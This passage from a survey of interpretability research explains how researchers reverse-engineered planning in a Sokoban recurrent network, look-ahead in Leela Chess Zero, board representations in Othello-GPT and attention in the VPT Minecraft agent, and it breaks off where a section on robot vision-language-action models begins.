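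In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and released the network that later work reverse-engineered. They trained it on 900,000 levels with IMPALA, an online actor-critic algorithm. It has 1.29 million parameters, about as many as MemoryDT. Its input is a 10 × 10 image in which each pixel's colour shows what one square contains, so, like MemoryDT and unlike the maze agent, it doesn't have to learn to recognise objects.

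The network's behaviour already suggested planning. It solves 4.7% more levels if it receives the first observation six extra times before it may move. It also sometimes walks in circles early in a level, although every step reduces its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it these six "thinking steps", about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, so most of the circling probably serves to delay a push until the network has run for more ticks.

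### A plan that probes can read

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for its plan one square at a time. They labeled each square with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, using "never" for either label if the event would not happen. They then trained linear probes to predict each square's labels from the 32 numbers that one layer's cell state, c, holds for that square.

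Such a probe has only 160 weights, and it did far better than one given the raw board. The network must therefore have computed something about its own future moves. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probe's input hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

The predictions form chains of arrows when drawn on the board, usually connecting boxes to targets. Bush's group saw some chains grow forward from boxes and others backward from targets, several at a time. A longer route sometimes replaced one that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks.

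To test whether the network acts on this plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The edits worked best in the third layer, where they led the agent to solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of the agent levels and 80.6% of the box levels. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence for the second level of explanation, although they had to repeat the "never" edits at every step. In an appendix, they also reported evidence of planning in a ResNet agent.

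Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on hard levels from a standard collection, with no convenient second route. Their box edits changed the move as intended 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. For edits to the agent's own moves, the corresponding figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

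They also trained a probe to find the value the network might assign to each plan, but the probe failed. They found no sign of several plans active at once. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing alternatives.

### Reading the plan from single channels

That conclusion did not last. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, went back to the same network and inspected its 96 hidden-state channels one by one. The ICLR conference published the work in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The researchers sorted the channels as follows:

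| Group | Channels | What a high activation on a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | a box will leave the square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | the agent will leave the square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | a mixture of planned directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | the agent's next move, marked at its own square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | the same move, marked across the whole board |
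| Entity | 8 | mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Each direction has several channels, partly because they cover different periods. Short-term channels predict roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels predict moves ten to fifty steps ahead.

Suppose one box has to move right across a square, and another later has to move down across the same square. The short-term right channel is active first and inhibits the short-term down channel, while a long-term channel stores the "down" move. Once the first box has passed, the inhibition ends and "down" transfers to the short-term channel. Bush's probes could not have shown this arrangement, because they predicted only the next push from each square.

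Taufeeque's group tested which channels carry the plan from one move to the next by removing the channels' memory. They replaced the activations in a set of channels with those the network computes from the previous board alone, starting from an empty state. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. Because removing memory from more channels should do more damage, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the rate fell by 41.3%. The plan is thus mainly in the path channels, though the other channels also hold some useful information.

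They then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. The studies' results for the two kinds of movement are:

| Study | Levels | What the researchers edited | Agent movement | Box movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | handcrafted, two routes | probe directions, layer 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | standard, hard | probe directions, best case | 20.7% | 82.5% |
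| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | standard | labelled channels | 53.2% | 86.3% |

The first row measures whole routes on purpose-built levels, so it isn't comparable with the others. In the other two rows, channels clearly beat probes for the agent's movement, but the difference for boxes is within the margins of error. The levels may also have differed in difficulty. Edits to the next-action channels succeeded about 99% of the time, but this is less impressive because those channels lie just before the output.

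Some of the channel labels are imprecise. The researchers used linear regression to predict each channel from the current board and the network's future moves. The correlation was 66% for box-movement channels, 48% for combined path channels, and 40% for unlabeled channels. These figures understate the fit because a linear model misses part of what a channel does, but the combined path channels don't look clearly distinct from the unlabeled ones.

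Channels are more useful than probes mainly because they help researchers interpret the weights. A convolutional kernel connects one channel to another, so once researchers know that one channel represents "box goes right" and another represents "box goes down", they can read the kernel between them as a rule about planning.

### How the kernels build a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the rules with a level in which a box can reach its target by two equally short routes, down then right or right then down.

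The encoder, the network's first two convolutional layers, starts both routes. These layers are linear, so the researchers could read their effect on each gate from the combined 9 × 9 kernels. The kernels for a box-right channel activate squares to the right of a box and, in most such channels, to the left of a target. Both routes are visible in the channels by the second tick.

Plan-extension kernels then lengthen the plan. Straight kernels copy activation to an adjacent square along the channel's direction, and separate kernels extend the plan forward from the box and backward from the target. These kernels contain some of the game's rules of movement, since a box that moves right arrives one square to the right, and the default is to push it right again. Other kernels make turns by passing activation between channels, for example from box-right to box-down. They have smaller weights, so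 the plan tends to turn only where it can't continue straight.

On their own, the straight kernels would extend the plan past the target or into a wall. The encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative values at those squares to cancel the activation that spreads there.

The network uses a further mechanism to handle dead ends. On a 20 × 20 test level, the chain growing backward from the target reaches a junction and continues straight, because the straight kernels are stronger. It then turns and runs into a wall, where the activation becomes strongly negative. The extension kernels copy negative activations as well as positive ones, so the negative activation spreads back along the path. This weakens the failed branch at the junction, and the alternative grows until it meets the chain coming from the box.

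When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels in which a plan had faded beside a square with negative activation. The edit stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term channels, where other mechanisms also suppress plans.

In the two-route level, neither route is blocked, so "down" and "right" are both active at the box's square. Short-term channels reinforce themselves and inhibit channels for other directions. By the end of training, the average strengths of these connections are about 0.5 and 0.2. Leaving out every other input and all nonlinearities, one update would be

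new down = 0.5 × down − 0.2 × right

new right = 0.5 × right − 0.2 × down.

Each update multiplies the sum of the two activations by 0.3 and their difference by 0.7, so the difference more than doubles relative to the sum. If "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, "right" is negative after four updates. In the real network, other inputs keep the winning direction active. "Down" wins there because its connection to itself is slightly stronger, and the competition at the box's square is settled by the sixth tick. When Taufeeque's group set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes remained active.

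The agent-movement channels copy the winning box route, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box. Their own extension kernels plan the walk to the box. The local next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's square, pooling spreads it across the board, and the fully connected network converts it into an action. After the move, the new observation adds an activation of the opposite sign at the new positions, which erases the completed step.

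### Whether this is search

In the two-route level, the network holds two plans at once, and one suppresses the other. The 2024 study tested for this with a value probe and found nothing, even though the path activations help determine which plan the network keeps. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't compute something.

The 2025 version also calls these activations an analogue of a value function, the part of a planning program that scores each plan. The analogy is loose because the agent loses 0.1 reward per step, so a proper score would favour short routes, but the path activations do not measure length. The network usually picks the shortest route because plans grow by one square per convolution, so the shortest one connects first.

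To demonstrate this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both stopped two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one.

The published abstract is more cautious than the earlier version. It describes the kernels as "part of a learned transition model" and does not mention a value function. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the phrase "sort of a value function", but still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a hypothesised kind of trained network that itself pursues a goal by searching through options. The Sokoban network's mechanism is much clearer than whether it qualifies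 as a mesa-optimizer, which depends on how closely its activations must resemble a score.

### Larger boards as a test

An account of the weights should predict what happens when someone changes them. The convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the fully connected network can't, so for larger boards the researchers replaced it with a 135-parameter probe trained to predict the next action from the top layer.

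With this replacement, the network solved the dead-end level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. The channels showed that it failed because the plan weakened as it grew and disappeared after 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards had never required the kernels to carry the plan further.

If that diagnosis is right, stronger kernels should extend the plan's reach. Taufeeque's group multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, and the network solved the level at 40 × 40. The same change increased the size of the largest zigzag corridor it could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. But when the multiplier was 1.4, the plan on the 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

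The result supports the general mechanism more than the details, because the change strengthened every kernel between hidden states, including those of unlabelled channels. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well, which suggests that planning also depends on other kernels.

### Why it worked without a token sequence

The hidden state has the same spatial layout as the board. Some channels are offset by a square or two, but after correcting for this, the researchers could overlay each channel's map on the level and see the plan develop. A 3 × 3 kernel also applies the same nine weights at every square, so a rule found at one square holds at the others. MemoryDT's embedding does not share weights between squares.

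Individual channels are interpretable because the gates act on each channel separately, as the ReLUs do in the CoinRun agent. The researchers therefore didn't need a sparse autoencoder to find most of the units worth labeling.

The recurrence was also simpler than the architecture allows. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state c with its average at the start of every step, performance fell by 21%. Doing the same to the forget gate f reduced it by less than 3%, but averaging h or any of the other gates left the network unable to solve a single level. Most of the information that matters therefore passes from tick to tick through h and its kernels. The researchers could largely ignore the separate memory that makes an LSTM hard to follow, though doing so leaves out whatever accounts for the 21% drop.

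The researchers could rank the channels that contributed to each gate and work through the network one gate at a time, so they did not need a running sum from the input to the action scores for any of this.

Sokoban suits this approach unusually well. What happens to a box depends on the neighbouring squares, so a 3 × 3 kernel can express a rule of the game. The network uses its recurrent state to continue a calculation. Unlike MemoryDT, it doesn't need to remember an object that has gone out of sight, because the whole board is always visible. The Sokoban results therefore don't show whether a recurrent agent's memory of a past observation would be as easy to read.

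### How general and how complete the account is

The mechanism also appeared in other training runs. Taufeeque's group trained four more networks and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of inhibition between directions. The automatic labels are imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% for box and agent channels on the original network. Even so, examining four more networks is a better check than Bloom and Bailey's single additional transformer.

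The plan representation also appears in related designs. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) applied Bush's probes to new ConvLSTM agents that run only once per move. A four-layer agent had the more complete plan at first, but a two-layer agent caught up within a few moves. The paper did not study the kernels, so its result extends the first level of explanation but not the third.

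Finding the plan may no longer take much human effort. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether the network forms plans. Without web access, the team recovered 75.8% of the findings in Bush's paper on average. It did best at probing, did worse at interventions and at explaining how plans form, and missed that the network plans from both ends. Bush's paper may have been in the models' training data, but memory alone can't explain the score, since a different system built on one of the same models recovered only 6.1%.

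Taufeeque and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no one else has explained such a complex algorithm in as much detail. They acknowledge that language models are more complex networks, but argue that the algorithms explained in them are simpler or that the explanations apply only to a particular prompt. Work on look-ahead in chess networks also covers particular mechanisms. Other explanations are very thorough, but they cover tiny networks that perform tasks such as modular addition.

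The claim is plausible for agents. It is harder to judge across all networks, because the researchers measure an algorithm's complexity by the size of its causal graph, which depends on how finely someone divides the steps. Many of their demonstrations also use a few levels built to isolate one mechanism. A stricter test would run the described algorithm as a separate program and count how often it chooses the same move as the network.

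The study reaches the third level for much of the planning process. It does not reach the fourth, and the researchers call it a partial reverse-engineering. They can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. Plans also tend to grow towards boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares, and nobody knows what steers them. Some of the 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter more on harder puzzles.

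The comparison with decision transformers is also uneven because several teams studied the DRC over a number of years, guided by a specific hypothesis about planning, while one or two people worked on MemoryDT and then moved on. The work on the Sokoban network shows that an actor-critic can be explained in depth even if it has no tokens or attention, but not that this takes less work than explaining a decision transformer.

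## Chess and Othello transformers: squares as tokens and moves as tokens

Bloom's decision transformers differ from the actor-critics in both architecture and training, since they learned by imitating recordings. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, partly separates these two differences. Its network is a transformer with the policy and value outputs of an actor-critic, and its training games come from self-play guided by search. Each of its tokens is a square of the board, whereas a token in MemoryDT belongs to a moment in the episode.

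### How Leela learns

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of Leela with 109 million parameters and 15 layers of 24 attention heads. The model receives a position as 64 tokens, one per square, and every square can attend to every other. The policy output scores a move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves (the source) and the square where it lands (the target). The value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

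In self-play, the network chooses moves with the help of a tree search, which visits a move more often if the policy gives it a high probability or if it leads to positions with a high value. Training then pushes the policy towards each move's share of the visits, and the value towards the result of the game. For example, if the policy gives a sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the search makes 480 of its 800 visits to it, the policy's new target for the sacrifice is 60%.

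As in PPO, Leela's policy and value share one network body and train on data from the agent's own play. But Leela's policy learns to copy the output of a search instead of learning directly from rewards. This is still imitation, as in MemoryDT, but the search plays better than the network alone, whereas MemoryDT mostly imitated a deliberately erratic player.

The version that Jenner's group studied learned from search games produced by an earlier model, so it provides little evidence about transformers trained online with PPO. The source of the games may not matter much, at least for playing strength. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found that Leela-style transformers became almost equally strong whether they learned from the games of convolutional networks or of other transformers.

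### Future moves on their own squares

Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the network looks ahead without the search. They guessed it would store a future move on that move's squares, since the policy output reads the immediate move from its squares.

They began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solves but a much smaller convolutional network does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the first move's target square is g6 and the third move's is h4.

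For activation patching, they needed a second position that differed from the first in one important detail. They generated hundreds of small changes, such as adding a pawn, and chose one that made Leela abandon the correct move but hardly affected the small network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time.

The altered square mattered most in early layers, the third move's target square in middle layers, and the first move's target square in late layers. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

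The twelfth attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the example, g6 would attend to h4. In 29.8% of puzzles, the weight on this connection was the largest of the head's 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights for the position. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while removing the other 4,095 had a much smaller effect.

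Other heads attend along the lines that a particular piece moves on. Jenner's group counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from attending to the third move's target, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

Finally, they trained a probe shaped like an attention head. Given the first move's target t, it scores each square y as a possible target of the third move by

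score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c,

where h is a square's activation vector and U, V and c are learned. It found the correct square 92% of the time, against 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. The puzzles favour the probe, because they all have one clearly best line and Leela solves every one.

### Where the look-ahead account is weaker

In 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, Black's reply lands on the square White has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. When the reply lands elsewhere, the effects are weaker, and removing L12H12's single weight has less effect than removing all the others.

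Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. L12H12 was the most important head when the first two moves shared a target and the third had a different one. When all three targets differed, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate.

Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes recovered the seventh move's target square with low accuracy, though still better than probes on a random network. Patching the fifth move's target square had an effect in most groups of puzzles, and L12H12 also seemed to carry information back from that square.

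Cruz also built 609 puzzles with two first moves that Leela rated about equally. Disrupting the third move's target in one line often made the network favour the other line. This is better evidence of control than the earlier patches, which only made Leela worse at finding the right move. It is still weaker than the evidence from Sokoban, where researchers wrote a route into the network and the agent followed it. Cruz could not say whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

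No one has explained the weights behind L12H12's attention either. Leela adds a second term to its attention scores, and a small network computes that term from the whole board. Jenner's group used the combined attention weights without analyzing this term separately, and they expected it to make it much harder to understand where those weights come from.

### Reading a move from every layer

Leela does not have the clean running sum that Turner missed in the maze agent. Most recent transformers normalise a copy of the residual stream before each component reads it. Leela normalises the stream itself after every attention layer and every MLP:

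h ← normalise(2.34 h + f(h)),

where f is the attention layer or MLP. An earlier component's output therefore passes through many normalisations before it reaches the policy. That was no obstacle to Jenner's patching and ablation.

The logit lens has to account for those normalisations. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek did this by setting f to zero in all later layers and keeping the normalisations without their bias terms. They then passed all 64 squares through the policy output, as the model normally does, whereas a language model's logit lens reads one token at a time.

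To check that the readings meant something, they made the policies from different layers play each other. Layers are numbered from 0, and the ratings use the policy's top move:

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14, the full network | 2,268 |

The intermediate policies' ratings rise with depth, so these policies are meaningful, but they don't converge smoothly on the final policy. Up to the middle layers, their move rankings have almost no correlation with the final ranking.

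### Solutions that the last layers override

In some puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but a wrong move first in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues called these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, against 23,601 solved ones chosen by the same criteria. Some of the forgotten solutions could be due to chance, since there are many layers in which the right move might appear. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the final MLP does most of the overriding. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points in ordinary play.

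Jenner's three tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square still had an unusually strong effect, L12H12 still carried information back from it, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network's value output also favored the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. When Sandmann's group reran the training search on these positions, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training objective would have favored that move.

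Most forgotten solutions (87.3%) involve a sacrifice, and the network usually replaces them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. They measured how much each layer's policy favours moves with features such as improving king safety or reducing the opponent's threats, and found that late layers shift towards safer play. They computed the direction in activation space that strengthens each preference and shifted the activations in the opposite direction. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

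With the same intervention, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but no longer solved 129 others. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the intervention does more than restore solutions the network had already found. Puzzles tend to have aggressive solutions, so a general push towards aggressive moves would help with many of them. The steering shows that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but not how the final MLP implements that preference.

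Finding a mechanism inside an agent does not show that it determines the agent's actions. Someone who had found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it determines the move would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of the forgotten puzzles.

### From single heads to features

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to analyze a whole network instead of one mechanism. They trained sparse replacements for the MLPs and attention layers of a newer Leela model. For the MLPs they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce a layer's output from its input, and for attention they used a similar method. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature or neuron responded to one thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05.

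In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. Copying this feature onto h7, which no rook defends, cut the queen move's probability to 9.3%. Removing a feature for White's pawn on g2 raised it to 90.6%. They concluded that the network gave too much weight to defence, which fits what Sandmann's group found in an older model.

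This analysis is more detailed than the earlier studies because it links named features into a chain for a particular position. But the links come from intervening on sparse substitutes, not from reading Leela's weights, and many features remain hard to interpret. Across 1,000 positions, the influential features concentrated on the chosen move's source and target squares in the later layers, as expected from the design of the policy output.

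### AlphaZero as a comparison

Jenner's group describe the square tokens as their starting point for analysing the network, and Sandmann's group list them among its advantages for interpretability. DeepMind's AlphaZero offers a test of this because it learned chess by much the same combination of self-play and search, but with a convolutional network.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, mainly used probes to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations. Many could be predicted accurately, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many became predictable at about the time in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. The researchers also split the activations into factors, several of which a person could interpret. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge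 Gap*, searched for new concepts as sparse directions in the activations. They kept those that another AI agent could learn and taught them to four grandmasters through puzzles.

These studies mostly locate representations, the first level of explanation. McGrath and Schut studied what chess knowledge AlphaZero encodes rather than whether it looks ahead, and their methods don't show what patching would have found. The difference from the Leela results may therefore not be due to Leela's tokens.

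Much of Jenner's analysis should carry over to convolutional networks, because a convolutional layer also has a vector for every square, which a researcher can patch just as easily. Bush and colleagues read the Sokoban plan from vectors like these.

The experiment on L12H12 is harder to repeat on a convolutional network. Attention can connect g6 to h4 in one step, through one weight that a researcher can delete. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out that convolutions handle such long-range interactions poorly because each one covers only a small area. With 3 × 3 detectors, information takes seven layers to cross the board and mixes with other information on the way. The transformer's advantage here comes from attention between squares, not simply from having a vector for each square.

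Monroe and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between a 191-million-parameter transformer and a 195-million-parameter convolutional network, both built for Leela. When choosing moves directly from the policy, the transformer was rated 2,374 and the convolutional network 2,096. They compared the networks' playing strength but did not repeat the interpretability analysis on the convolutional one.

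### When the tokens are moves

Othello-GPT is also a transformer, but its input is the list of earlier moves rather than the board. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual model as having eight layers and 25.3 million parameters. The model learned to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, so it was not trained to win.

In Othello, placing a disc flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's discs. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the discs' colours means following every flip. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained probes to recover the board from the network's activations. Nonlinear probes succeeded, but linear probes for black, white and empty did poorly, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

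Linear probes had worked poorly because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, and linear probes then worked well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that their accuracy rises from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth.

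Let b be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is "mine" when m = b × t is +1. If the network stores m along some direction, recovering the colour requires computing b = m × t. This product is XOR again, which no linear probe can compute. A probe trained only on Black's turns would work on those turns but give the opposite answer on White's.

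A failed probe can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong coding. A moderately successful probe can also mislead. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared both kinds of probe with a baseline that uses where players placed discs but ignores flips. The black-or-white probe added nothing to this baseline, while the mine-or-yours probe recovered about 93% of what the flips add.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the stored board by adding "mine", "yours" or "empty" directions to the residual stream, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the network held a second copy of the board. They removed the probe's directions after one layer and trained a new probe. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than chance, compared with 99.4% before the removal. Each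 square has its own probe, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for what the separate directions have in common.

Leela's designers avoided the coding problem by labeling pieces as the player's or the opponent's and turning the board to face the player to move. Othello-GPT had to learn the equivalent of this, and researchers then had to guess that it had done so.

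### What the early layers keep track of

Zhang's (2026) UCLA master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, repeated the probing on a smaller transformer that plays on a 6 × 6 board. Linear probes reached 98.0% with the relative labels and 75.5% with the black and white labels.

Zhang then trained transcoders and tried to explain each feature with a decision tree over about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game. The trees explained 58.1% of the features in the first layer almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99), but only 1.8% in the sixth and last layer. The transcoders barely affected the network's accuracy, so Zhang attributes the decline to the representations themselves. However, 13% of the features seemed to depend on facts missing from the list.

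Many of the easy features describe the list of moves, not the board. A typical one is active until somebody plays on square 27. Editing these features changes the model's predictions. After a move on square 32, Zhang swapped the features for "the move was 32" and "the move was 18", and the probability of a reply that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. Features in later layers describe the board itself. Switching off nine fifth-layer features for an opposing disc on one square raised the probability of a move that would be legal without that disc from 0.02% to 7.37%. Similar edits one or two layers earlier did almost nothing. All of these experiments used a single game, so they show that editing features can control predictions, but not how reliably.

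The task is similar for chess models trained on written games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) used a linear probe to sort each square into one of 13 classes: empty, or one of six pieces in either colour. When each token is a single character, it also matters which characters are probed. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen et al., 2024) notes that some characters carry little information about the board, and that halfway through a move, at the "f" of "Nf3", there is no definite board to recover.

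What an attention map means also depends on whether the tokens are squares or moves. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar examined a model that writes each move as two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. They averaged the attention of its 144 heads over 1,000 games and found one of four regular patterns in 37 of them, such as attending only to one player's earlier moves or only to earlier destinations. These patterns follow the notation, whereas Leela's knight heads follow the way a knight moves. Averaging exaggerates this contrast because it blurs any attention that depends on the position. Still, a token like "e4" in this model refers to a piece leaving or reaching e4, not to what stands there now.

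### How much depends on the token

Leela, Othello-GPT and the transcript models are all transformers that play board games, but researchers had to approach them quite differently. In Leela, they could patch a square or delete a connection between two squares from the start. In Othello-GPT, they first had to find how the model represented the board, and for a while they looked for the wrong form of representation. We therefore can't tell much about how easy an agent will be to interpret just from knowing that it is a transformer.

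Monroe and colleagues argue for square tokens because they show where on the board a feature is active. They trained transcoders on a model that predicts human moves. Some features made no sense from the positions that activated them most, but became clear once the researchers saw which squares they were active on. They call these results preliminary. They also say that earlier architectures did not naturally support this kind of analysis. That is fair for chess models that use moves as tokens, or for one that turns each convolutional channel into a token. It is much less fair for ordinary convolutional networks, because researchers have long overlaid their channels on the board.

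Leela and Othello-GPT differ in more than their tokens, since Leela also receives the current position and Othello-GPT has to calculate it. A cleaner test would give two networks the same information about the same games, one with squares as tokens and one with moves, and compare how much the same analysis explains in each. Square tokens don't seem to reduce performance. Monroe's 79-million-parameter model predicted 57.1% of human moves, against 55.7% for a move-token model with 355 million parameters.

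Tokens are also easy to choose in chess. The board has 64 fixed squares, and two of them are enough to specify almost any move. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge that anyone extending the approach to another domain would first have to work out what to use as tokens instead of squares.

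## Transformer agents that act from camera images: Minecraft and robots

A camera image has no natural units like the squares of a chessboard, so designers either compress the whole frame into one token or cut it into patches that don't line up with objects. Agents that act from camera images are also far larger than Bloom's decision transformers. Researchers can steer some of their behaviour, but nobody seems to have traced any of it through the weights the way Bloom did for collisions.

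### One token per frame in Minecraft

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied VPT (Video PreTraining), a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters. A convolutional network turns each frame into a vector. Four transformer layers with 16 attention heads each then process the latest 128 frames (6.4 seconds), and the agent outputs key presses and mouse movements.

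VPT first learned to imitate 70,000 hours of human play. It then trained to make a diamond pickaxe, using online reinforcement learning for more than 230,000 hours of game time. It succeeds in 2% of episodes, taking 3 to 10 minutes. Jucys and colleagues analysed a single checkpoint, so they did not compare the agent before and after reinforcement learning. That comparison might have shown what online training changes inside a transformer.

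VPT's convolutional network comes first, so the agent recognises objects, or fails to, before there is any token sequence. Its attention maps show only which frames the agent attends to. Together, the attention heads always covered the last three or four frames and a few older ones, such as those in which a block broke or a message announced a new tool. The agent may use these older frames to identify which stage of its long task it has reached. When the researchers wiped its memory at every step, it barely managed to chop one log, but this doesn't test the idea because it removed the recent frames too.

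One head attended mostly to every fourth frame. It kept doing so when the researchers showed the agent the same frame 1,000 times, so the pattern does not simply reflect what is on the screen. The head may have learned this pattern because the animation of the agent's swinging arm repeats every four frames.

For the ablations, Jucys and colleagues replayed a recorded 15-second episode and zeroed each of the heads' 8,192 output numbers, one at a time, at every frame. No single number mattered when the agent was nearly certain whether to attack. Measuring the effect in log probabilities gave almost the same result, so the softmax alone does not explain it. But zeroing one number in 8,192 is a very small change. An earlier study removed the entire most influential first-layer head, which shifted the agent's preference for attacking, but the agent still completed its tasks.

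The best-known result came from a guess about VPT's behaviour, not from studying the network's internals. Image classifiers often rely on incidental cues, so the researchers put a villager in brown clothes under some tree leaves and fenced it in. VPT punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation. But if VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk, as they believe, it was pursuing its usual goal and the error was in its perception. A picture of the convolutional network's activations showed no clear boundary between villager and tree, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

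They also tried steering VPT by taking the difference between its activations for a tree and for an empty field, multiplying it by three and adding it to the first transformer layer's MLP. VPT then punched empty air and could no longer do things it had managed before. Subtracting the difference stopped it from punching a tree in front of it. This only crudely reaches the second level of explanation.

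### How a robot model produces a movement

A vision-language-action model starts as a network trained on images and text, which developers then fine-tune on recorded robot demonstrations. It receives camera images, cut into patches, and an instruction such as "put the white mug on the plate". *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs, and direct logit attribution can be used in only one of them.

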